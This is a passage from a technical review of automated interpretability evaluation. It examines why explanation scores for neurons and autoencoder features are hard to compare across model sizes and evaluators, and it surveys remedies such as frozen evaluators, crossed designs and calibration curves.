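### Neurons of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B

Comparing published averages for neurons across studies can be misleading. In Chen's sample of 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4's explanations had a mean simulation score of 0.16. Choi and colleagues report a mean simulation score of 0.61 for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about five times as many parameters. For neurons in the base version, Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 for random explanations.

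A reader who compared the two simulation scores would conclude that neurons become much easier to explain as networks grow. A reader who saw only the fuzzing score would conclude that the larger network's neurons are close to unexplainable. The studies differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| | GPT-2 XL, Chen's sample | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues |
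|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.16 (mean) | 0.61 (mean) | 0.55 (median) |
| Metric | Simulation | Simulation | Fuzzing |
| Unit | Neuron | Positive or negative side of a neuron | Neuron, when among the 32 most active on a token |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Passages for the explainer | Strongest activations | 10 to 20 with the strongest activations | 40 from the whole activation range |
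| Explanations per unit | One | Best of 25 | One |
| Scorer | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Test passages | 5 top, others random | 20 top, 5 random | 100 activating from the whole range, 100 non-activating |

The metrics alone rule out a direct comparison with the fuzzing score, because no fixed formula converts simulation scores into fuzzing scores.

The two results for Llama can both be right. Choi and colleagues tested explanations mainly on the strongest activations, whereas Paulo and colleagues sampled equally from every tenth of the activation range. A polysemantic neuron may have a clear pattern only among its strongest activations, so its explanation would score well on the first test and badly on the second. Choi and colleagues note that, for this reason, their descriptions do not represent a neuron's full behaviour.

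They also made the task easier by explaining each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For example, a neuron they label "West/East coast" has its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones on text that mentions the east, so a single explanation would have to cover both.

The GPT-2 XL and Llama scores are at least of the same type, but most of the 0.45 gap between them could come from the evaluation. Switching from the tuned simulator to an untuned Llama 3.1 70B accounts for about half of the gap, since it lowered Choi and colleagues' mean to 0.38.

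The remaining 0.22 includes the effect of choosing the best of 25 explanations. Choi and colleagues print five candidate explanations for only one neuron, and the best of them scored about 0.6 above the average. If selection raised the overall mean by a third as much, or about 0.2, it would account for nearly all the rest of the gap. The fine-tuned explainer, the more readable prompt and the larger share of top passages could each add to the difference too. Choi and colleagues caution that many differences, including the subject model and the text collection, could explain why their scores exceed OpenAI's.

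After these corrections, the larger network's neurons might score higher, lower or the same, so the published numbers don't show the direction of a size effect. Two networks from different families would also be a weak basis for a trend.

### Several sizes scored by one evaluator

Heap and colleagues come closest to varying only the size of the subject model. They tested five models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained with the same recipe, and kept the explainer and scorer the same. Fuzzing scores rose with the size of the subject model, whereas Bills and colleagues had found that scores for neurons fell as size increased.

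However, the autoencoders grew along with the subject models. Each had 64 features per dimension of the subject model's activations, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Since 32 features are active on each token at every size, the average feature fires on about one token in 1,000 in the smallest model and one in 8,000 in the largest. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders have more specific features, so the text that activates each feature is easier to tell apart from other text.

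Their own checks cast some doubt on this explanation. When they varied the number of features per dimension on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128, also an eightfold range, the scores remained stable. Paulo and colleagues found that an eightfold increase raised the median fuzzing score on Gemma 2 9B by 0.03. Autoencoder size may explain a small rise, but perhaps not all of it.

The amount of training data could have the opposite effect. Heap and colleagues trained every main autoencoder on 100 million tokens, so each feature of a large autoencoder had about an eighth as many activations to learn from as a feature of a small one. When they trained autoencoders for Pythia-1B on only 1 million tokens, scores declined sharply with depth. Undertraining an autoencoder can therefore produce the same pattern that OpenAI attributed to later layers. Training on 1 billion tokens made little difference for the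 70M and 410M models, which suggests that 100 million tokens were enough at those sizes, but they did not report this check for the 6.9B model.

The randomised networks are a more serious problem for interpreting the rising trend, because their scores also rose with size although they had learned nothing from text. At least part of the rise must come from something other than what larger models learn. One possibility is that wider networks have more room to keep the vectors of different tokens apart, which makes it easier for an autoencoder to assign a feature to a single token.

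Scores rose faster with size for randomised networks than for trained ones. The direction of the size trend therefore depends on the measure, because the trained network's raw score increases while its advantage over a random network shrinks. A researcher who wanted to know how well explanations capture what a network has learned might reasonably prefer to measure that advantage and report a decline.

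Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers (16 versus 24), because it is wider. Scores fell with depth in Pythia-410M but not in Pythia-1B. A trend across model size can therefore reflect either parameter count or number of layers. Heap and colleagues also sampled layers differently across models, using an autoencoder for every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1B model and every fourth layer of the 6.9B model.

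Van der Ben and colleagues used the same two explainers and the same scorer on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and the larger model scored lower on all four measures. With Gemini Flash as the explainer, the gaps were 0.068 on simulation and 0.057 on purity. With GPT-4o-mini, they were 0.044 and 0.026, and the gaps on detection and fuzzing were also smaller. The four scores are not independent, because they are based on the same explanations, and these changes could be due to chance. But the changes fit the concern that an explainer may lose more on one subject model than on another.

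Besides size, these two networks differ in model family, and different groups trained their autoencoders. The study also used layer 8 of 12 in Pythia, two-thirds of the way through the network, but layer 16 of 32 in Apertus, which is halfway. The average simulation score for Apertus varied between nominally identical experiments by more than twice the difference between the two networks' average scores.

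Differences between model families can be large even at the same size. Paulo and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with the same evaluator:

| Units | Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing / detection | Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing / detection |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.83 |

Gemma's neurons score higher than Llama's, but its autoencoder features score lower. This may be partly because the Llama autoencoder has twice as many features. In a study with only one network per size, it would be easy to mistake differences like these for an effect of size.

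*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a design better suited to finding a trend. The researchers trained two families of models across a thousandfold range of compute, fitted curves to both capability and interpretability measures, and used the curves to predict the results for Steerling, a model with 8 billion parameters. Fitting a curve to many models of one family makes the result depend less on any single network. The models have a built-in module that represents human-understandable concepts, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

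The prediction for Steerling's capability was fairly precise, with an error of at most 0.11 nats in the validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. The prediction for interpretability was much weaker, because it only placed the measures within their natural ranges, where almost any result would fall. The study therefore doesn't yet show that the interpretability of large models can be forecast from small ones.

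### Human judges and vision models

Using human evaluators is another way to avoid differences between language-model evaluators. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image-recognition networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They had reason to expect larger networks to be more interpretable, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and networks with more units have less need to pack several concepts into each unit.

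Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. The score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 0.5. Nobody writes an explanation, so the score is free of explainer errors. About 30 people judged each of 767 units, giving more than 130,000 responses.

The researchers chose each unit by drawing a layer at random and then drawing a unit from that layer. Many vision networks have more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have given those layers more weight. Sampling by layer removes one way later layers can distort a comparison of averages.

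Zimmermann and colleagues also tested synthetic images in place of real ones as examples. An algorithm generates such images by adjusting them until they strongly activate a unit. Researchers had mostly tuned its settings for GoogLeNet, so using those settings for every network would have favoured GoogLeNet, just as an explainer can favour the subject model it suits. They therefore adjusted the most important settings for each network until the images activated its units to a comparable degree.

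With real images as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data improved the scores, even in a comparison where the training set grew from 1 million to 400 million images. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With synthetic images, networks that recognised images more accurately seemed to score lower.

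This is good evidence against the idea that larger networks automatically become easier to understand, at least in vision and over this range of sizes. It is weaker evidence about language models. The largest network in the study has about a seventeenth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and the networks differ in design as well as size. Human judges, like any fixed evaluator, may also make more mistakes on one network's units than on another's for reasons unrelated to the units' consistency.

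The 80 per cent figure also depends on an easy test, because the two new images were among those that activate the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, people were much less accurate. A network can look fairly interpretable on its strongest activations while most of its units' behaviour remains unexplained, as with simulation scores on top-activating passages.

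## Ways to keep scores comparable when evaluators change

### A frozen evaluator

If two studies use the same explainer, scorer, prompts and code, a change of evaluator can't explain a difference between their scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. It requires every metric to be deterministic and reproducible, and it uses GPT-4o-mini to both explain and score the features. The model judges 14 passages per feature: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in a way that favours stronger activations.

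SAEBench does not seem to have changed its judge. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) announced the beta version, and a March 2025 notice there points to Karvonen and colleagues' paper for version 1.0, which names GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The software's installation page, SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, still calls for an OpenAI key, and Chanin left the settings at their defaults in 2026. But an OpenAI key gives access to many models, and the paper does not give a dated version of GPT-4o-mini.

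Companies also retire models. OpenAI states that after its shutdown date a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, which researchers' programs use. According to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. In *Deprecation notice*, an email that a user posted on the same forum, OpenAI gave three to six months' warning for a group of older models, including the audio and search versions of GPT-4o-mini. ChatGPT follows a different schedule from the API, and when OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged for the time being.

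A model can also change while its name stays the same. The user who started the thread asked which version the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would point to after the shutdown. If a study uses an undated name, its evaluator could change without any change to its code.

Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model. Llama 3.1 70B is a natural candidate because several studies have already used it, though researchers would also have to keep its numerical precision constant. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compressed it to 4 bits per weight. A local copy also provides the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which are needed for the form of simulation that takes less compute. Paulo and colleagues note that providers of the leading closed models withhold these probabilities.

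Partial access to these probabilities may not be enough. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator and read only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, 21 of 100 passages failed because at least one position had no number from 0 to 10 among those tokens. With the top 100 tokens, 88 of 11,590 passages still failed. Reading the probabilities of all eleven numbers directly from the model would avoid the problem.

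Even an unchanged commercial model may not repeat its answers exactly. When Chen sent identical questions to the commercial scorer Jev twice, fewer than 10 per cent of its predictions for individual tokens matched exactly. The two sets of predictions still correlated at 0.995 or higher, so the effect on average scores should be small.

The surrounding code has to stay fixed too. Chen found that a revision to delphi, EleutherAI's library, made one setting do the opposite of what its name means, so the same configuration can produce different test passages before and after the revision. Recomputing activations is also risky. Chen's recomputed activations for GPT-2 small had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's stored values without the special token that marks the start of a text, compared with 0.98 with it.

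Freezing the code also preserves its faults. In the version of delphi that Chen examined, 10 of each feature's 50 activating test passages were also among the explainer's examples. Scores from that version are comparable with one another but probably too high.

Freezing the evaluator removes differences between studies that come from changing its models or code. The evaluator may still make more mistakes on subject models of one size than another, so scores can show a false trend with size. Chanin's repeated runs show that average scores are stable when the evaluator stays fixed, but they don't test for this bias.

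### Re-scoring old explanations

If a study stores its explanations, test passages and true activations, later researchers can rescore the explanations with a new scorer. Rescoring two studies with the same scorer removes differences due to their original scorers, but not those due to their explainers or test passages.

Chen's comparison on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons shows that re-scoring is practical. OpenAI's 2023 release included enough information for Chen to reproduce GPT-4's published score on every neuron almost exactly, and then to score the same explanations with Jev and Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison involved only one subject model, so it did not test whether re-scoring makes comparisons between subject models more accurate.

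Re-scoring a small sample may not be enough to detect a difference between evaluators. In a pilot with 40 neurons, Jev scored 0.025 higher than GPT-4, which could easily have been chance ($p = 0.27$). With all 400 neurons, the difference was 0.037 with a standard error of 0.006. With the same spread, the standard error for 40 neurons would be about 0.019, so even a difference of 0.037 would have been hard to detect in the pilot.

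Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs are harder to re-score because the website did not store which tokens it had marked. On 112 of 1,001 runs, the published score also differs from the one Chen recomputed from the stored verdicts.

Generating new explanations as well would remove the difference between explainers, and it adds little to the cost when each feature is scored on many passages. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that GPT-4o-mini could explain a million features for $160 and score them on five passages each for $125. With 100 passages per feature, scoring would cost about $2,500, so explanations would make up 6 per cent of the total. The old explanations are still useful for isolating the scorer's effect, but for comparing subject models, it makes more sense to write new explanations for both models with the same explainer.

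### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every evaluator scores every subject model. This can reveal whether the measured difference between subjects depends on the evaluator, which a single frozen evaluator cannot show. The smallest version has two subjects and two evaluators. The table shows invented detection scores for a small subject and two possible results for a large one.

| Subject model | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Gain |
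|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Large, result A | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Large, result B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The interaction is the large subject's gain minus the small subject's gain:

$$I = (S_{\text{large, new}} - S_{\text{large, old}}) - (S_{\text{small, new}} - S_{\text{small, old}}).$$

It is −0.02 in result A and +0.02 in result B. If it were zero, the choice of evaluator would not affect the gap between the subjects.

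A nonzero interaction can appear even when an evaluator has no bias between subjects, because weak scorers compress all scores towards chance, which is 0.5 for detection. Comparing the scores' distances from chance helps to identify this effect. In result A, the new evaluator raises the small subject's distance from 0.20 to 0.30 and the large subject's from 0.16 to 0.24. Both grow by a factor of 1.5, so the old evaluator may just have been weaker overall. In result B, the large subject's distance grows from 0.16 to 0.28, a factor of 1.75, so changing the evaluator affects the two subjects differently even after allowing for compression.

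If the new evaluator is more accurate, result B means that part of the large subject's apparent disadvantage came from the old evaluator. However, the four scores can't show which evaluator is right, since the new one might, for example, have been trained on published explanations of the large subject. If both evaluators share a weakness on large subjects, the interaction can be zero even though both are wrong.

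An interaction is also harder to measure than a difference between two scores because it combines the random errors of four scores. For SAEBench's automated interpretability test, Chanin calculates that two single-run averages must differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably distinguished. The same formula gives a threshold of about 0.022 for an interaction, and neither result in the table would reach it. Averaging several runs of each evaluation would lower the threshold.

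Van der Ben and colleagues ran part of such a design, using two explainers on two subjects with one scorer. A full design would also vary the scorer. With two scorers, it would need eight scores and could show whether a strong explainer's advantage appears only with a strong scorer.

### Calibration curves

If the old evaluator is no longer available for new subjects, researchers could convert its scores with a calibration curve. They would score the same features with both the old and new scorers, fit a curve that predicts the new score from the old one, and apply it to the remaining old scores. EleutherAI suggested this in 2024, after finding that scores correlate across scorer sizes, but did not build a curve. Once a scorer's retirement is announced, researchers would have only the months before its shutdown to collect the shared scores.

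A curve can correct any distortion that depends only on the old score, including a shift or uniform compression. It fails when two features with the same old score gain different amounts from the new scorer. In the example above, a curve fitted on the small subject multiplies every distance from 0.5 by 1.5. It converts the large subject's 0.66 to 0.74, which is correct in result A but 0.04 too low in result B. In result B, the gap between the subjects would therefore be 0.06 with the curve but 0.02 with the new evaluator. Testing the curve on a subject not used to fit it would expose this error.

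Random error in the old scores also biases the conversion to new scores. Suppose the two scorers agree exactly apart from independent noise, and noise makes up half of the variance in the old scores. A line fitted by least squares to individual features then has a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, because extreme old scores are partly due to chance and the line pulls them towards the average. If two large groups of features truly differ by 0.10, the line converts this difference to 0.05. Fitting the line to group averages, or correcting its slope for the measured reliability of the old scores, would reduce the bias.

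A conversion curve may be too imprecise for individual features even when there is no bias. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracies correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.65, so a straight line can explain only 42 per cent of the variance in Claude's accuracies. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was 0.88 and the share explained was 77 per cent. Some of the unexplained variance is noise, but a conversion from the 8B model would still predict Claude's accuracy on any single feature poorly.

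### Raising evaluator strength until scores stop moving

Another approach is to upgrade the evaluator until the scores stop changing. If the evaluator makes negligible errors in applying the explanations, further upgrades should have no effect, and two studies with different strong evaluators could be compared. This approach does not require any particular model to remain available, and it leaves fewer evaluator errors in the scores than freezing a weak evaluator would.

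One kind of score can stop rising with stronger scorers while another keeps rising. On Gemma 2 9B features, replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the scorer raised simulation scores but not fuzzing scores. Whether a score levels off can also depend on the subject model and test items, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than Llama 70B on Neuronpedia's fuzzing items for GPT-2 small.

In a comparison across sizes, the largest subject model is the most important one to test. A scorer may handle the short, simple explanations for a small model well but still make mistakes on explanations with several conditions for a large one. Testing only the small model would miss these mistakes and leave the large model's scores too low. The scorer and explainer also need separate tests, since a better scorer can't recover details that the explanation leaves out.

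Scores can also stay about the same when the evaluator changes and still be inaccurate. Paulo and colleagues found that replacing their 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve embedding scores, although these scores agree only weakly with human ratings. The scores may have stopped improving because the method is limited rather than because they were already accurate.

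Easy test items can also make scores plateau, because random non-activating passages rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI proposed taking non-activating passages from features with similar directions, because those passages are more like the activating ones. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that many explanations can't distinguish these similar features. A better explainer might therefore raise scores on the harder items even if it made no difference on random ones.

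Researchers have observed plateaus, but the studies discussed here do not test whether two evaluators that have both reached a plateau give the same result for subject models of different sizes.

### A checklist and a stability check

Readers can apply these remedies to published scores only if papers report how they obtained them. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist:

| Field | What to report |
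|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating passages and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | At least one measure of how repeatable the scores are |

The checklist has no entry for the scorer. Its fields cover only what van der Ben and colleagues studied, and they kept the scorer fixed, though they acknowledge that changing it can affect scores. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist without reporting a choice that can shift an average score by 0.05 or more. A scorer entry should give the model's version and numerical precision, the prompt and, for yes-or-no tests, the cut-off for answering yes, since Chen's results show that the question format can matter as much as the model.

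To check whether scores are repeatable, researchers run the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, such as the random draw of passages. They calculate the intraclass correlation of the scores and the overlap between the lists of top-scoring features. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap is at least twice what chance would produce. Comparing the wording of explanations cannot replace this check, because the wording stayed similar even when scores changed a lot.

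Van der Ben and colleagues recommend random draws as the default factor because they take the fewest resources to repeat. None of their four scores would pass this check on either subject model, since the highest intraclass correlation across draws was 0.349. They describe passing as a minimum condition for comparison and have not tested whether results that pass are more likely to hold up in later studies.

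The same check could be repeated with several scorers to see whether feature scores stay the same when the scorer changes. Passing it would not make comparisons between subject models safe, because two scorers can agree closely within each subject model while one of them gives lower scores to every feature of the larger model. That bias would only show up in a crossed design, where every scorer scores features from every subject model.

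### Scores without an explainer or a large scorer

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test uses no explainer, so it avoids explainer errors. The evaluator sees five passages and picks the one that does not activate a given feature. The other four activate that feature at levels within the same tenth of its activation range, and the intruder activates some other feature.

The test still depends heavily on the strength of the language model used as the evaluator, and Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing. Claude's accuracies on 56 features of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, had a correlation of 0.84 with people's accuracies. The correlation between two people was 0.87 on a set of 40 features. A strong evaluator can therefore rank features much as people do, at least for this small model. Comparing models of different sizes would require the same evaluator or a crossed design,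 because an evaluator might find the intruder less reliably on a larger model's features.

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language model with a text encoder of 22 million parameters. The encoder converts passages into vectors, and the method checks whether a new activating passage $q$ is closer to known activating passages $E^+$ than to non-activating ones $E^-$:

$$\Delta = \text{mean similarity}(q, E^+) - \text{mean similarity}(q, E^-).$$

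For a new non-activating passage, the two terms swap places. This method needs neither an explainer nor a large scorer, and the encoder is small enough to archive. But its scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's accuracy on the intruder test. The encoder judges the passage as a whole and is not very sensitive to which token activates the feature. The scores still depend on the encoder, and Paulo and Belrose tested only one.

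Paulo and colleagues' embedding score is similar but compares passages with a written explanation, so it still depends on the explainer. It costs about $50 for 100,000 features, less than a tenth of the price of detection with Llama 70B. Paulo and colleagues recommend such cheap scores for quick tests and for separating clearly bad explanations from good ones. Limiting the scores to these uses is reasonable because they agree weakly with human judgments.

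Intervention scoring tests a description $z$ of a feature's effect on the output, using text that the subject model writes with and without the feature's activation increased:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right].$$

A strong enough intervention can make the subject model repeat one word, which would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Matching strength also matters when comparing subject models, since the same increase in activation may affect one model more than another.

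The method does not require predicting when a feature fires, but it still needs a language model to write the description and supply the probabilities. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for both. Trained features scored higher than random ones, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones, but they did not test how a stronger model would change the scores.

Some benchmarks don't need a language model as a judge. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), for example, evaluates autoencoders with a fixed set of contrasting story pairs. Its results have a rank correlation of over 0.7 with SAEBench's, so the two benchmarks broadly agree but can still rank similar autoencoders differently.

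Another alternative is SAEBench's sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from one or a few features. Chanin found that scores from the most reliable version, which uses 113 datasets, varied by only 0.001 to 0.002 between runs. Sparse probing measures whether features match concepts that researchers chose in advance, not whether an arbitrary feature has a clear description.

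Chanin also tested sparse probing on artificial data with known true features. The probing scores were generally higher for autoencoders that had recovered those features better, but they reached a ceiling early. With 16 features per classifier, accuracy on single concepts was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Explanation scores can't be checked this way, because the artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.
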